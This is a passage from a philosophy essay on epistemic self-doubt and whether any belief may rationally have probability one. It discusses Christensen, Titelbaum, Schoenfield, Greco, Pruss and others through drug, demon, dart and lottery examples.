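Christensen's *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007) imagines that he has proved a fairly complex theorem of logic, T. He has checked the proof several times and is extremely confident that it is correct. But he would not bet his house against a nickel on it, because balancing his checkbook has taught him that he can check a calculation repeatedly and still miss a mistake. He uses M for the claim that T is false and that he believes it because of a cognitive mistake. He then faces a conflict.

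1. He knows that he can make mistakes without noticing, so his credence in M should be above 0.
2. If M is true, T is false.
3. His credence that T is false must therefore be at least as high as his credence in M, which leaves his credence in T below 1.
4. But T is a logical truth, and the axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1.
5. So he cannot allow for his own fallibility and also have credences that obey the axioms.

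A proof that contains a slip may still have a true conclusion, so M is different from the claim that his proof contains a slip. A 1% chance of a slip therefore does not require a 1% doubt about T.

Christensen rejects the possible reply that a proof of T is also a proof that M is false, and so gives him the best reason he could have to dismiss M. In his example, he works out the proof after having coffee with his friend Jocko, and his palms are sweaty with excitement. A trusted colleague then tells him that Jocko has been slipping people a drug that makes 99% of them prone to reasoning errors, with sweaty palms as the only noticeable symptom. The other 1% are immune. He could use the reply's reasoning to conclude that he must be immune because his proof is correct. That would be absurd, even if the proof is correct and he is immune.

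The conflict can also arise for a perfect reasoner, because she might not know that she is perfect. A spotless record does not rule out a future mistake. She cannot confirm that she is perfect by proving 10,000 theorems and counting each as a success, because she would be relying on her own reasoning to check itself, like testing a fuel gauge against its own reading. Christensen thinks the same doubt applies even to "everything is identical to itself", because a drug or a demon might make a falsehood seem self-evident.

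He concludes that three ideals of rationality conflict: our credences should respect logic, fit our evidence, and fit what we believe about our own reliability. People with limited information cannot always meet all three. He compares this with Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong will. If I might have made a mistake about T, something has already gone wrong, because either I am certain of T and ignore that possibility, or I am uncertain and fail to respect logic.

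Christensen still accepts obeying the axioms as an ideal. He thinks ideals of rationality can compete, just as scientists value both simplicity and fit with the data but sometimes have to sacrifice one for the other. He is more worried about conditionalization. T has a probability of 1 given any evidence, so conditionalizing on the news about the drug cannot lower his confidence in T.

His argument rules out complete certainty in T (a credence of 1), but not a credence of 99.999%. He says that even someone who had never made a mistake in logic could not be certain they hadn't made one this time. That may be right, but such a remote possibility might deserve a credence of one in a billion.

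### Whether rationality permits doubts about logic

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, defends the requirement that creates the conflict, which is that ideal rationality demands logical omniscience, or certainty about every logical truth. He compares two demons. One gives its victim false experiences, which makes her wrong about the world but not irrational. The other makes contradictions seem true to her, which he thinks damages her rationality. He explains this by saying that experience justifies our beliefs about the world, while logical facts themselves justify our beliefs about logic. If he is right, news about a drug cannot take away anyone's justification for believing T.

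But Smithies agrees that ordinary people should not bet their houses on their proofs. He distinguishes ideal standards of rationality from ordinary ones, which take human limitations into account. He borrows the example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally, the player would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit him with the racquet, so he should leave the court. Similarly, an ideal reasoner would accept the bet on T, but the rest of us should turn it down.

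Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that even ideal reasoners should sometimes doubt logical truths. In one example, Dr. Smart, a logician who never makes a mistake, proves a logical truth, L, and then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning. If she remains certain of L, she seems to be treating this evidence as misleading, which would be dogmatic because she has no independent reason to think she is immune to the drug. Her perfect reasoning does not help, because she is not entitled to be certain that it is perfect.

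According to Skipper, Smithies would have Dr. Smart think that her proof of L is most likely flawed but that L is undoubtedly true. Skipper objects that she would then have to regard herself as lucky without good reason. His objection is convincing, because even if the logical facts justify believing L, she can discover those facts only by reasoning, and she now has good grounds to distrust her reasoning. Skipper goes further than Christensen and concludes that ideal rationality does not require certainty about logic.

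Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, points out a problem with that conclusion. Suppose we allow people to doubt that if all humans are mortal, then Socrates, who is human, is mortal. We must then also allow them to be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. If we dropped every requirement to be certain of logical truths, we would have no rules of consistency left.

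Titelbaum defends a similar view about rationality itself, the Fixed Point Thesis, according to which mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality. We can rationally believe many falsehoods when our evidence is misleading, but he thinks falsehoods about the requirements of rationality are an exception. (He means requirements that we could in principle work out without relying on experience.)

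Titelbaum's argument starts from the principle that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. Suppose rationality requires me to believe something but also permits me to think this belief is forbidden. If I give up the belief, I violate the requirement, and if I keep it, I hold a belief I think is forbidden. I would be irrational either way, so rationality cannot permit me to think the belief is forbidden. He then extends this result to other mistakes about what rationality requires.

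Brian Weatherson rejects the principle. In his example, Frances correctly believes that she may lie to prevent a murder, until brilliant professors persuade her that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe then comes to the door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks she should lie, and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that any reason to believe the professors is equally a reason to act as they advise, so it is hard to see how she could be bound to believe them but not to follow their advice.

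The residual-error argument also ends with a claim about what rationality requires, namely that nobody should have extreme credence in ordinary truths. If Titelbaum is right and rationality in fact demands extreme credence that we have hands, nobody can rationally accept that conclusion, however persuasive the argument seems. If rationality instead forbids extreme credence, nobody can rationally believe that it is required. On Titelbaum's thesis, whichever side is mistaken is also irrational, but the thesis doesn't help anyone find out which side that is. As he states it, the thesis also forbids only false beliefs, so people who have not made up their minds do not violate it.

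### Adjusting a credence to a track record

Sherrilyn Roush has proposed a rule for correcting our credences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains. Let q be a claim, P(q) my credence in it, and PR an objective probability, which I can estimate from how often I have been right. The rule is:

P(q | P(q) = *x* and PR(q | P(q) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

If my credence in a claim is *x*, and the probability that the claim is true given that I have that credence is *y*, then my credence should become *y*. This rule follows from the laws of probability and David Lewis's principle that our credences should match what we think the objective probabilities are.

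The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. Suppose she has kept records of how often her diagnoses are right when she is rested and when she has missed a night's sleep.

| Her credence in a diagnosis | How often she is right when rested | How often she is right after a night without sleep |
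|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 70% | 75% | 65% |

If she is 95% sure of the embolism, she should keep that credence if she is rested and lower it to 80% if she has not slept. If she is rested and only 70% sure, she should raise her credence to 75%, because she tends to be too cautious at that level. If she thinks there is an even chance that the sleepless night has affected her, she can average 95% and 80% to get 87.5%.

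The rule does not resolve Christensen's conflict. A theorem has an objective probability of 1, so *y* is always 1 and the rule never requires us to doubt a theorem. We could instead ask how likely a sentence is to be true if we seem to have proved it. Christensen considers this but worries that it would make the quality of the actual reasoning irrelevant. If Cherry reasons flawlessly and Kelly blunders, Cherry's confidence seems more rational than Kelly's, even if they have equally good reasons to trust themselves.

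### Evidence of malfunction and the fact that people make mistakes

If the doctor learns that she has missed a night's sleep, she has a new reason to think she may be wrong. Being told that doctors make mistakes gives her no new reason when she is rested, because her credence of 95% already allows for being wrong one time in twenty. Lowering it to 90% because she is fallible would count the same mistakes twice.

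The mere fact that we are fallible therefore calls for lower confidence only if we have not already taken it into account. Someone who is 100% sure of a theorem because they have a proof has not done this, and neither has someone who simply adopts the probability that an argument gives its conclusion. But someone who is 99.999% sure of having hands because people so rarely turn out to be wrong about this has already allowed for ordinary human error, although we cannot use that record to estimate how likely a demon is.

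A person's credence may already reflect doubt about their own reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Andy Egan and Adam Elga. A teacher believes that a student's name is Sarah. He would once have been 99% sure, but his memory is getting worse, so he is 90% sure. He then hears someone call her Kate, which he thinks is 20 times as likely if her name is not Sarah. His credence falls from 90% to about 31%, whereas it would have fallen from 99% to only about 83%. He already allowed for his bad memory by starting at 90%, so he should not lower his credence again for that reason. The encyclopedia objects that the calculation does not explain why he should start at 90%. Roush's rule could supply that figure if the teacher knew how often he now gets names right.

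I can admit that I am fallible and still be nearly certain of particular beliefs. If I had a million beliefs, each with a credence of 99.999%, I would expect about ten of them to be false and could still be 99.999% sure of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does show that I cannot coherently be more than 99% sure of a claim, know that I am, and also think there is a 5% chance that this particular belief is a confident mistake. But admitting that I am fallible does not require me to give every belief a 5% chance of being wrong.

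Specific evidence can have a much larger effect. Suppose that people under the influence of Jocko's drug are as likely to accept a false theorem as a true one. If there is a 1% chance that I am immune, in which case my theorem is true, and a 99% chance that I am no more reliable than a coin toss, my credence should be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 50%.

Disagreement can be just as serious. Suppose two people independently work out the answer to a yes-or-no question, and each makes a mistake one time in a hundred. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one. So each should apparently lower their confidence from 99% to 50%, although their general reliability has not changed. Titelbaum, however, thinks that whoever evaluated the evidence correctly should stick to her opinion.

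Philosophers disagree about nearly every argument against the demon, which is a good reason to trust each argument less. But nearly all of these philosophers think that we have hands, so their disagreement gives us much less reason to doubt that we do.

### Why give up some beliefs and not all of them

We seem to avoid general skepticism if a drug gives us reason to doubt a proof but the mere possibility of a demon gives us no further reason to doubt that we have hands. *Deferring to Doubt* (Schoenfield 2022) argues that nobody who is simply trying to believe the truth could justify treating the two cases differently.

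In one of her examples, a police detective starts out 50% confident that each of two suspects is the thief. She works through the night and concludes, correctly and on good evidence, that Lucy is the thief. Her partner then tells her that her late-night reasoning has been no better than chance. Many philosophers think the detective should go back to 50%. But she could reason, "I was right tonight if Lucy is the thief. The fingerprints and the letter show that she is. So I must have been lucky."

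To rule out this answer, philosophers usually say that the detective must set aside the reasoning Alex has questioned and ask what she would think without it. Schoenfield calls this looking at things from a perspective of doubt. We "defer to doubt" if we adopt the credence that seems right from that perspective.

We can set aside much more than one night's detective work. If we set aside induction, which is drawing conclusions about the future from the past, we cannot recover the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. If we set aside all our beliefs about the external world, we may not be able to recover the belief that we have hands. Hardly anyone gives up these beliefs for this reason, so people who think the detective should give up hers have to explain how her case differs.

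Katia Vavova's explanation resembles the distinction between a malfunction and bare fallibility. The detective has good reason to think she made a mistake, even if she doesn't rely on her reasoning about the thief. Someone who sets aside induction merely has no reason left to think they are right. Schoenfield replies that this difference cannot help anyone decide what to believe, whether or not they have already set their reasoning aside.

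- If the detective still relies on her reasoning, she has the fingerprints and the letter as well as Alex's warning. Together they suggest that she was lucky, so keeping her belief looks like the best way to be accurate.
- If she has set her reasoning aside, 50% looks best. But people who have set induction aside will likewise think it best to stop expecting the sun to rise, because they see no grounds for expecting it. Lacking a positive reason to suspect a mistake does not help them.

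Schoenfield concludes that we cannot determine when to defer to doubt through deliberation aimed at truth. She infers that we may keep a belief or give it up in response to higher-order evidence, and that we may be skeptics or not. Her challenge does not apply to three groups: people who think the detective should not go back to 50%, skeptics, and anyone who can argue their way back to ordinary beliefs from every perspective of doubt, as Descartes believed he could.

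She also suggests why we defer to some doubts and ignore others. Someone who designs a robot to explore Mars might program it to discard calculations made on a low battery, but would not want it to discard all its information about Earth. Evolution may similarly have made us sensitive to errors that our ancestors tended to make. Schoenfield warns that this explanation cannot justify our habits to a skeptic, because accepting it requires us to trust our beliefs about the world.

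Her challenge depends on the claim, which she calls crucial and not at all obvious, that ordinary conditionalization would not return the detective to 50%. If it did, the detective could treat Alex's warning like any other news and would not need to set anything aside. Schoenfield's 2025 draft *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* examines a way to make conditionalization return the detective to 50%, which is to treat our own reasoning as we would a thermometer.

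Her main example is a cargo pilot who thinks there is an even chance that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She studies her dials and becomes confident that she does. Ground control then tells her that she has had hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that makes pilots no better than chance at judging such evidence, even though they feel normal. Suppose we treat her judgment as the reading of an instrument. Let *p* be her credence before the reading, and let *r* be the probability that the instrument is right, which is the same whether or not there is enough fuel. After a reading of "enough", her credence should be:

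*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

If she starts at 50% and the instrument is 99% reliable, the formula gives 99%. If the instrument is no better than chance, *r* is 0.5 and the formula gives *p*, so the pilot should return to her starting confidence, whether that was 50% or 80%.

Schoenfield argues that this approach works for eyesight and testimony but fails if the pilot's judgment is about what it is rational to believe. On this approach, the dials alone cannot make it rational for her to be confident that she has enough fuel, because she also needs the reading of her "instrument". But that reading is her judgment that the dials do make it rational, so if she understood the approach, she would know that her judgment was false.

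The draft therefore sketches an alternative that distinguishes the credence the pilot would report immediately from the one she would reach after careful reflection. Before she works anything out, she can treat the result of her reflection as an expert's report. When she learns about the hypoxia, she stops trusting that report. She can do this without doubting what rationality requires. Schoenfield offers this as a description of what people like her are doing when they give up such beliefs, not as a theory of ideal reasoners.

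She does not apply the sketch to skepticism, but it may provide the reason she could not find in her earlier paper. When the pilot hears about hypoxia, she learns that one of her instruments is unreliable. When she is reminded that demons are conceivable, she learns nothing about her instruments that she had not already considered. She can therefore go back to 50% confidence about the fuel and remain sure that she has hands, because in both cases she responds only to new information. This would not persuade a skeptic, because it works only if she gave the demon a very low credence to begin with.

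### Holding a sound argument against the demon

Suppose Nadia has found a sound argument that there is no demon. She is 99.9% sure of it, but she has felt equally sure of ten earlier arguments and later found flaws in four of them. If we apply Roush's standard to the claim that her argument is sound, she should lower her trust in it to about 60%. Her reasoning is good, but her earlier arguments felt just as convincing, and she cannot tell by inspecting this one that it is not also flawed.

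According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz have tried to give more weight to good reasoning. In their example, Anton and Ana reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton reasons correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. Sliwa and Horowitz think both should be 60% confident in Anton's conclusion, because the evidence supports it. But Ana has no way of knowing that the evidence supports it, and Nadia would have been in the same position if her argument had been unsound.

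Smithies's standard of logical certainty would not help Nadia much, because it applies to ideal reasoners and "there is no demon" does not look like a truth of logic. Titelbaum's thesis might help if her argument were about what rationality requires, for example that it requires us to dismiss the demon. She could then rightly stand by her argument when other philosophers disagreed, but a rival with an unsound argument would think he could do the same.

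Nadia can lower her trust in the argument to 60% without becoming much less sure that she has hands. How sure she should be still depends on how probable she thinks a demon would be if the argument failed. If she puts that probability at one in a million, she can keep an extreme credence that she has hands, but not if she puts it at 1%.

If she learned that Jocko had put his drug in her coffee, she would have reason to trust the argument even less. The drug affects people's reasoning and not their eyesight, so this would give her no reason to think she had lost her hands. She would have to be less confident that she has hands only if that confidence depended on the argument.

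## Whether any belief may have probability one

Only a credence of exactly 1 leaves no doubt at all. Some philosophers think nobody should ever have a credence of 1, even about having hands. Others think we have a credence of 1 in whatever we believe. The first group's reasons may seem to support the residual-error argument, since both start from the idea that we could always be wrong.

### A credence that evidence cannot lower

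The usual objection to a credence of 1 is that conditionalization could never lower it. If I am certain of a claim H, then for any evidence E, "H and E" is exactly as probable as E, so:

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1

Suppose a woman wakes up in hospital to find a bandaged stump where her left hand was, and a surgeon explains the amputation. These experiences are, say, a billion times as likely if her hand is gone as if it is still there. If she was 99.9999% sure beforehand that she still had the hand, her odds move from about a million to one in favour to about a thousand to one against. If she was 100% sure, she has to conclude that the surgeon is lying and the stump is an illusion. In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang quotes David Lewis's complaint that such certainty amounts to "a firm resolve to never change your mind no matter what".

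In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky adds an argument from log odds. On the ordinary scale, 0.9999 and 0.99999 are closer together than 0.502 and 0.503. But moving from 0.502 to 0.503 takes less than a hundredth of a bit of evidence, while moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes more than three bits. In log odds, certainty is infinitely far from 0.99999, though on the ordinary scale it is only 0.00001 away.

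| Credence | Odds in favour | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 bits |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 bits |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 13.3 bits |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 to 1 | 19.9 bits |
| 99.9999999999% | About a trillion to 1 | 39.9 bits |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

A belief with probability one would have infinite odds, which we cannot reach however many bits of evidence we add. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as infinity is not an ordinary number.

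The argument shows that evidence of finite strength cannot take anyone from doubt to certainty, but not that all evidence has finite strength. If an experience would be impossible unless H were true, having it would make H certain in a single step. The dispute is over whether any experience is like that, and changing the scale cannot settle it.

### Tautologies and evidence

A complete ban on probability 1 would also conflict with standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to "A or not A" for every A. The law of total probability depends on this. When we split the probability of a demon between the case where an argument is sound and the case where it is not, we assumed that there was no third case.

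Yudkowsky accepts that he would have to rederive many theorems. He thinks no list of real possibilities is complete, since a die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor. We could complete the list by adding "or something else happens", but he dislikes using a "magical symbol" for everything he hasn't considered and hopes for a more elegant theory. We can be cautious about dice without such a theory. Most opponents of credence 1 exempt logical truths, although people who distrust their own reasoning may have grounds to doubt even those.

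Conditional probabilities cause more trouble for opponents of credence 1. Given that a coin landed heads, the probability that it landed heads is 1, and in general P(A|A) = 1. Someone who learns that the coin landed heads and updates by conditionalization replaces P(A) with P(A|A), and so becomes certain of their evidence. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, points out that someone who starts by giving every possibility a positive probability will stop doing so the first time they learn anything this way. Conditionalization therefore creates certainties as well as preserving them, which is awkward for opponents of credence 1 who rely on it.

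They can turn instead to a more general rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for experiences that make a claim more probable but not certain. If an experience raises my credence in E to *q*, my new credence in H should be:

*q* × P(H|E) + (1 − *q*) × P(H|not E)

For example, a patient hears a nurse through a door and becomes 95% sure that the nurse said "the hand is safe". If the patient would be 99% confident of having the hand if certain the nurse said this, and 30% confident if certain the nurse didn't, the patient's new credence is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 96%. Conditionalization is the special case in which *q*, the patient's credence that the nurse made the remark, is 1. Miller's reply to White works in much the same way.

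### Regularity and the infinitely fine dart

A milder form of the ban, which philosophers call *regularity*, requires us to give every possibility a probability above zero. Logical truths can still have probability 1, because their denials are not possible. Which other claims can have probability 1 depends on what "possible" means, and Tang finds problems with each of the usual answers.

The regularity principle lets a claim have probability 1 only if it could not possibly be false. Abner Shimony took "possibly" in the logical sense, and Lewis took it to cover anything that could really have been the case. On both versions, my credence that I have hands must stay below 1, because I might have been born without them. My credence that I exist must also stay below 1, because I might never have been born, although the cogito makes my existence the best candidate for certainty. For the same reason,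 I could not be certain that I was having an experience of blackness, even while I was having it.

Robert Stalnaker counted as possible only what is consistent with what a person knows. That allows me to be certain that I exist, but also of everything else I know, such as, in Tang's example, that no asteroid collided with the Earth in 400 BCE. If I know that I have hands, this version permits a credence of 1 that I do, so a skeptic cannot use it against me without first showing that I don't know that I have hands.

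Infinite cases are a problem for all these versions. Suppose an infinitely fine dart is thrown at a line and is equally likely to hit any point on it. If each point had a probability of one in a million, two million points would have a total probability of 2, which is impossible. Any other positive number leads to the same problem, because the line has infinitely many points. Each point must therefore have a probability of 0, yet the dart will hit one of them.

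Lewis and Brian Skyrms suggested giving each point an infinitesimal probability, greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek describes the result as an arms race, because infinitesimals can give every point the dart might hit a positive probability, but critics can then describe a larger set of possibilities. Alexander Pruss proved that regularity fails whenever there are more possible outcomes than available probabilities, so Hájek thinks the critics can always win. In *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, Easwaran also rejects the infinitesimals but agrees that any ordinary positive credence would be too high for some possibilities we can't rule out.

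Tossing a fair coin forever raises another difficulty. Let *x* be the probability that every toss comes up heads. This requires heads on the first toss, which has probability 1/2, and heads on all the later ones. The later tosses form another endless series, so the probability that they all come up heads should also be *x*. Then *x* = *x*/2, which is true only if *x* is 0. Williamson holds that the probability of at least one tails is exactly 1 even if we allow infinitesimals. Defenders of infinitesimal probabilities have to say that the two endless series have different chances of coming up all heads. This illustrates Parker's objection that regular probabilities force us to treat perfectly symmetric events differently. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) discusses this objection.

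The alternative also has a drawback. In *Not staying regular?*, Thong (2025) shows that several plausible claims about real-valued credences and a lottery over all the whole numbers cannot all be true.

The dart example also weakens the objection that a credence of 1 is permanent. Before the throw, I am 100% confident that the dart will miss the exact midpoint of the line. If I learn that it hit the midpoint, that confidence should fall to 0. The usual formula for conditional probability cannot give this result, because it would divide by the probability of hitting the midpoint, which is 0. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek concludes that the formula is inadequate as an account of conditional probability, and he recommends treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from other probabilities. On this approach, evidence that had a probability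 of 0 can lower a credence of 1.

But the dart example doesn't justify being 100% confident that we have hands. We can be that confident that the dart will miss a particular point because it could hit infinitely many others, whereas losing a hand happens to some people every year.

### Certainty that comes and goes

A different argument for credence 1 starts from everyday belief. Greco (2015), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*, notes that "it will rain" expresses more confidence than "there is at least a 99% chance of rain". Before the draw, someone with one ticket in a huge lottery can say "I will almost certainly lose", but it would be odd to say flatly "I will lose", however many tickets there are. If flat statements express beliefs, and no credence below 1 is high enough for a flat statement, belief seems to require a credence of 1.

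Greco's explanation is that we can't keep every conceivable possibility in mind, so we ignore most of them and divide our credence among the rest. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella may give rain 40% and sunshine 60%, and never consider that the meteorologist might have invented the forecast. Anything true in all the remaining possibilities gets a credence of 1.

The obvious objection to giving ordinary beliefs probability one is that nobody would act on such certainty if enough were at stake. Greco reads 9:55 on his computer and believes that it is 9:55, but he would not bet his life on it to win a penny. He replies that the offer makes him take seriously the possibility that the clock might be fast, so he no longer has a credence of 1. Clarke's *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) defends the same combination of views.

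In another of Greco's examples, a friend tells me that a party starts at eight, and I give this a credence of 1. I then remember that it is a surprise party and being late would be a disaster, so I check the invitation. I have learned nothing new about the starting time, but I now take seriously the possibility that my friend made a mistake.

Clarke models such changes with a "global" credence function that covers all possibilities, including those I currently ignore. With some invented figures, it might work like this:

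| Possibility | Global credence | If I ignore all mistakes | If I consider my friend's memory | If I consider everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The party starts at eight | 97% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| My friend misremembered the time | 2% | Ignored | 2% | 2% |
| The host has since changed the time | 1% | Ignored | Ignored | 1% |

The 98% in the fourth column is 97/99, rounded. My certainty disappears because I bring back a possibility I had set aside, not because I conditionalize on evidence against it. Greco accepts that conditionalization therefore cannot be the only way credences change.

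Greco also discusses a die that might land on its edge, a possibility Yudkowsky used to argue against certainty. In Greco's example, three children assume that a die will show one of its six faces. Scrooge then offers each of them a nickel if it does, but wants their savings and half of their lifetime earnings if it balances on an edge. When one child says that it might, the children stop taking the six faces for granted. Greco thinks they were certain until someone gave them a reason to care about the edge, while Yudkowsky's view implies that they should never have been certain.

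The philosopher Isaac Levi held a related view. If I fully believe something, I see no serious possibility that it is false, but I may still revise the belief later, either because a new observation contradicts it or to give a rival theory a fair hearing. I can therefore be certain now without resolving to be certain forever. This answers Lewis's complaint if we can revise our beliefs by something other than conditionalization. But Greco notes that Levi explicitly rejected the idea that practical stakes, such as the offer of a bet, should change which possibilities we take seriously.

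On Clarke's and Greco's view, people can have a credence of 1 that they have hands while washing up, and lose it when someone persuades them to take the demon seriously. In *Assertion, belief, and context*, Clarke (2018) uses his model to describe skeptical arguments, not to refute them. The view does not specify what credence people should have once they take the demon seriously, so they still have to decide how probable the demon is.

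### Belief with some doubt left over

Williamson thinks that even a credence of 1 is not enough for belief. In his example, Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times and that the chance of at least one tails is 1. She bets accordingly, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether tails will come up. Every toss then comes up heads. Indira was not wrong about anything, because that chance really was 1, but she would have been wrong if she had believed that tails would come up.

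This is not a problem for Greco, who says only that belief *requires* a credence of 1. But Williamson also denies that belief requires absolute certainty. He thinks believing something means being disposed to rely on it when deciding what to do, as people rely on what they know. We can have beliefs even though few of us would rely on any of them no matter how high the stakes.

Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, defends the more familiar view that belief is a credence above some threshold less than 1. She believes that London is in England and that Bern is in Switzerland, but she is more confident of the first, which would be impossible if both beliefs had a credence of 1.

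Gao, in *Credal sensitivism*, gives two further objections to identifying belief with credence 1. People sometimes give a small credence to being a brain in a vat and still believe things that would be false if they were. People also keep their beliefs while they are unconscious, when they are not taking any possibilities seriously. Gao agrees that high stakes can lower a credence, but holds that a person keeps a belief until the credence drops below the threshold for belief. If that threshold is 95%, someone whose credence falls from 98% to 96% still has the belief, but loses it if the credence falls to 90%.

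Dylan Dodd argues that belief leaves no room for doubt. As Keefe explains Dodd's argument, to believe something is to represent it as being the case, and such a representation does not leave its opposite open. A map that shows Amsterdam east of Paris, for example, does not leave open that it is to the west. Keefe replies that a map's content does not determine how far anyone should trust the map. This seems right, because I can read from it exactly where Amsterdam is supposed to be and still think there is a 1% chance of a printing error.

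She also doubts that we can explain changes in confidence by which possibilities people take seriously. An optimist and a pessimist may consider the same possible disaster and differ only in how much it worries them. An author who considers all the ways a claim might be false may become more confident of it, because none of them seems likely.

If the threshold for belief is below 1, it is hard to explain why belief should begin at 95% and not at 94.9%. Keefe answers that "believes" is vague, like "tall", and that some states are borderline beliefs. A more serious problem is that such a threshold allows a person's beliefs to be inconsistent. Suppose an author is 99.5% sure of each of 200 independent statements in her book. The chance that all of them are true is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a threshold of 95%, she believes every statement, yet she should think that the book probably contains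 a mistake. If the book had a thousand such statements, the chance of at least one mistake would be over 99%, so she would believe both that each statement is true and that at least one is false.

Keefe accepts that people can reasonably believe each premise of a valid argument and also believe that the conclusion is false. This happens only when several small doubts add up, so it does not affect the first step of the residual-error argument, which relies on what follows from a single claim.

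### "I know it, but I might be wrong"

Peter Unger argued in the 1970s that knowledge requires certainty and that certainty is absolute. He compared "certain" with "flat". If one surface is flatter than another, the second is not really flat. Similarly, if I am more certain that I exist than that I have hands, I am not really certain that I have hands, so I do not know it. Unger concluded that hardly anyone knows anything. On his view, Keefe would not know that Bern is in Switzerland, because she is more certain about London.

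Anyone who identifies belief with credence 1 comes close to this conclusion, since people usually assume that knowledge requires belief. Clarke and Greco avoid it only by letting context determine which possibilities count. On their view, I ignore the demon in ordinary life, so I can believe, and perhaps know, that I have hands.

Fallibilists reject Unger's first premise. If he uses "certain" so strictly that almost nobody is certain of anything, they see no reason why knowledge should require certainty in that sense. They might also question the comparison with flatness. A road is flat if it has no bumps that matter to drivers, even though a sheet of glass is flatter. Keefe mentions an equally relaxed sense of "certain", in which she is certain of what she had for breakfast. Fallibilists have the stronger argument, because "know" would be of little use if it applied to almost nothing.

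Fallibilists, who hold that knowledge is compatible with a chance of error, have to explain why it sounds odd to say "I know that I have hands, but I might be wrong". If they are right, this should be a sensible remark. Infallibilists think it sounds odd because it is a contradiction.

Fallibilists can reply that "I might be wrong" has two meanings. It contradicts "I know I have hands" if it means that what I know leaves open that I have no hands, but not if it means only that my evidence does not guarantee that I have them. Greco's account of conversation suggests why we tend to hear the first meaning. Someone who says "might" is usually asking us to take a possibility seriously, but by claiming to know, they have just implied that we can ignore it.

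The oddness disappears if we state the credence instead. In "I am 99.999% sure that I have hands, and there is a one in 100,000 chance that I don't", the credence may be too high or too low, but the sentence isn't contradictory, because its second half only repeats the first. So even if infallibilists are right that a bare possibility of error rules out knowledge, we could still be entitled to extreme credence.

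### Being sure without being certain

Pruss (2016), in *Being Sure and Being Confident That You Won't Lose Confidence*, looks for a state between confidence and certainty. He is sure that he has two hands but not certain, because there is a small chance that he is dreaming in hospital after an amputation. He suggests that people are sure of something if their credence is high enough that they are confident further rational inquiry would not make them lose their confidence.

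He finds that if being confident requires a credence of α, being sure requires a credence of 1 − (1 − α)².

1. Rational people cannot expect evidence to change their minds in a particular direction. If I expected to be less sure tomorrow, I should be less sure now. My present doubt must therefore equal the average of the doubts I might have later.
2. I lose my confidence if my doubt rises above 1 − α. Let *d* be my present doubt. The chance that my doubt ever rises that far is at most *d*/(1 − α), because otherwise the average would be greater than *d*.
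3. To be confident that this won't happen, I need the chance to be no more than 1 − α.
4. This is guaranteed if *d* is no more than (1 − α)², that is, if my credence is at least 1 − (1 − α)².

For example, if being confident requires a credence of 99%, it allows a doubt of one in 100. Being sure allows only the square of that doubt, one in 10,000, so it requires 99.99%. Someone at 99.99% could not expect a 2% chance of ending up with a doubt of one in 100, because that alone would make their average doubt two in 10,000, twice their current doubt. Pruss shows that no lower credence would always be enough. In log odds, the threshold is 6.6 bits for being confident and 13.3 for being sure, so being sure requires about twice as much evidence if we start from an even chance.

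Whether being sure requires extreme credence depends on how much credence counts as confidence. If confidence requires 99%, people can be sure with ten times the doubt that extreme credence allows. If it requires about 99.7%, being sure requires 99.999%. Pruss expects the standard for confidence to vary with the context. He offers his definition as a useful refinement of the ordinary word "sure" rather than a report of how people use it.

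The formula has limits in skeptical scenarios because it concerns the risk that inquiry will shake our confidence, and no inquiry would reveal a perfect demon. Someone with a 0.5% credence in such a demon could investigate for a lifetime without becoming any more or less worried. If confidence requires 99%, Pruss would still not count them as sure that they have hands, because inquiry might change a doubt of that size about another subject.

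Like Pruss's definition of being sure, a ban on probability 1 still allows extreme credence. Regularity forbids us to give the demon a probability of 0, but it allows one in a trillion. Having so small a doubt wouldn't make anyone closed-minded either. It corresponds to about 40 bits of confidence in having hands. When Xu told someone his name, he provided about 24 bits of evidence, so two independent pieces of evidence that strong against our having hands would be enough to convince us that we had none.

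## What a small doubt changes in action

A one-in-a-hundred doubt might affect what someone does, though a one-in-a-trillion doubt never will. Schwitzgebel disagrees with the common claim among philosophers that skepticism makes no practical difference. In the second half of *1% Skepticism*, he works out how doubts like his should have affected two of his own decisions.

### A leap and a book

Schwitzgebel had just been reading about people who dream that they have woken up. While crossing an empty campus to borrow more books on dreaming, he spread his arms and leapt, in case he was dreaming and could fly. He puts his credence that he was dreaming at about 0.3%, which is higher than usual.

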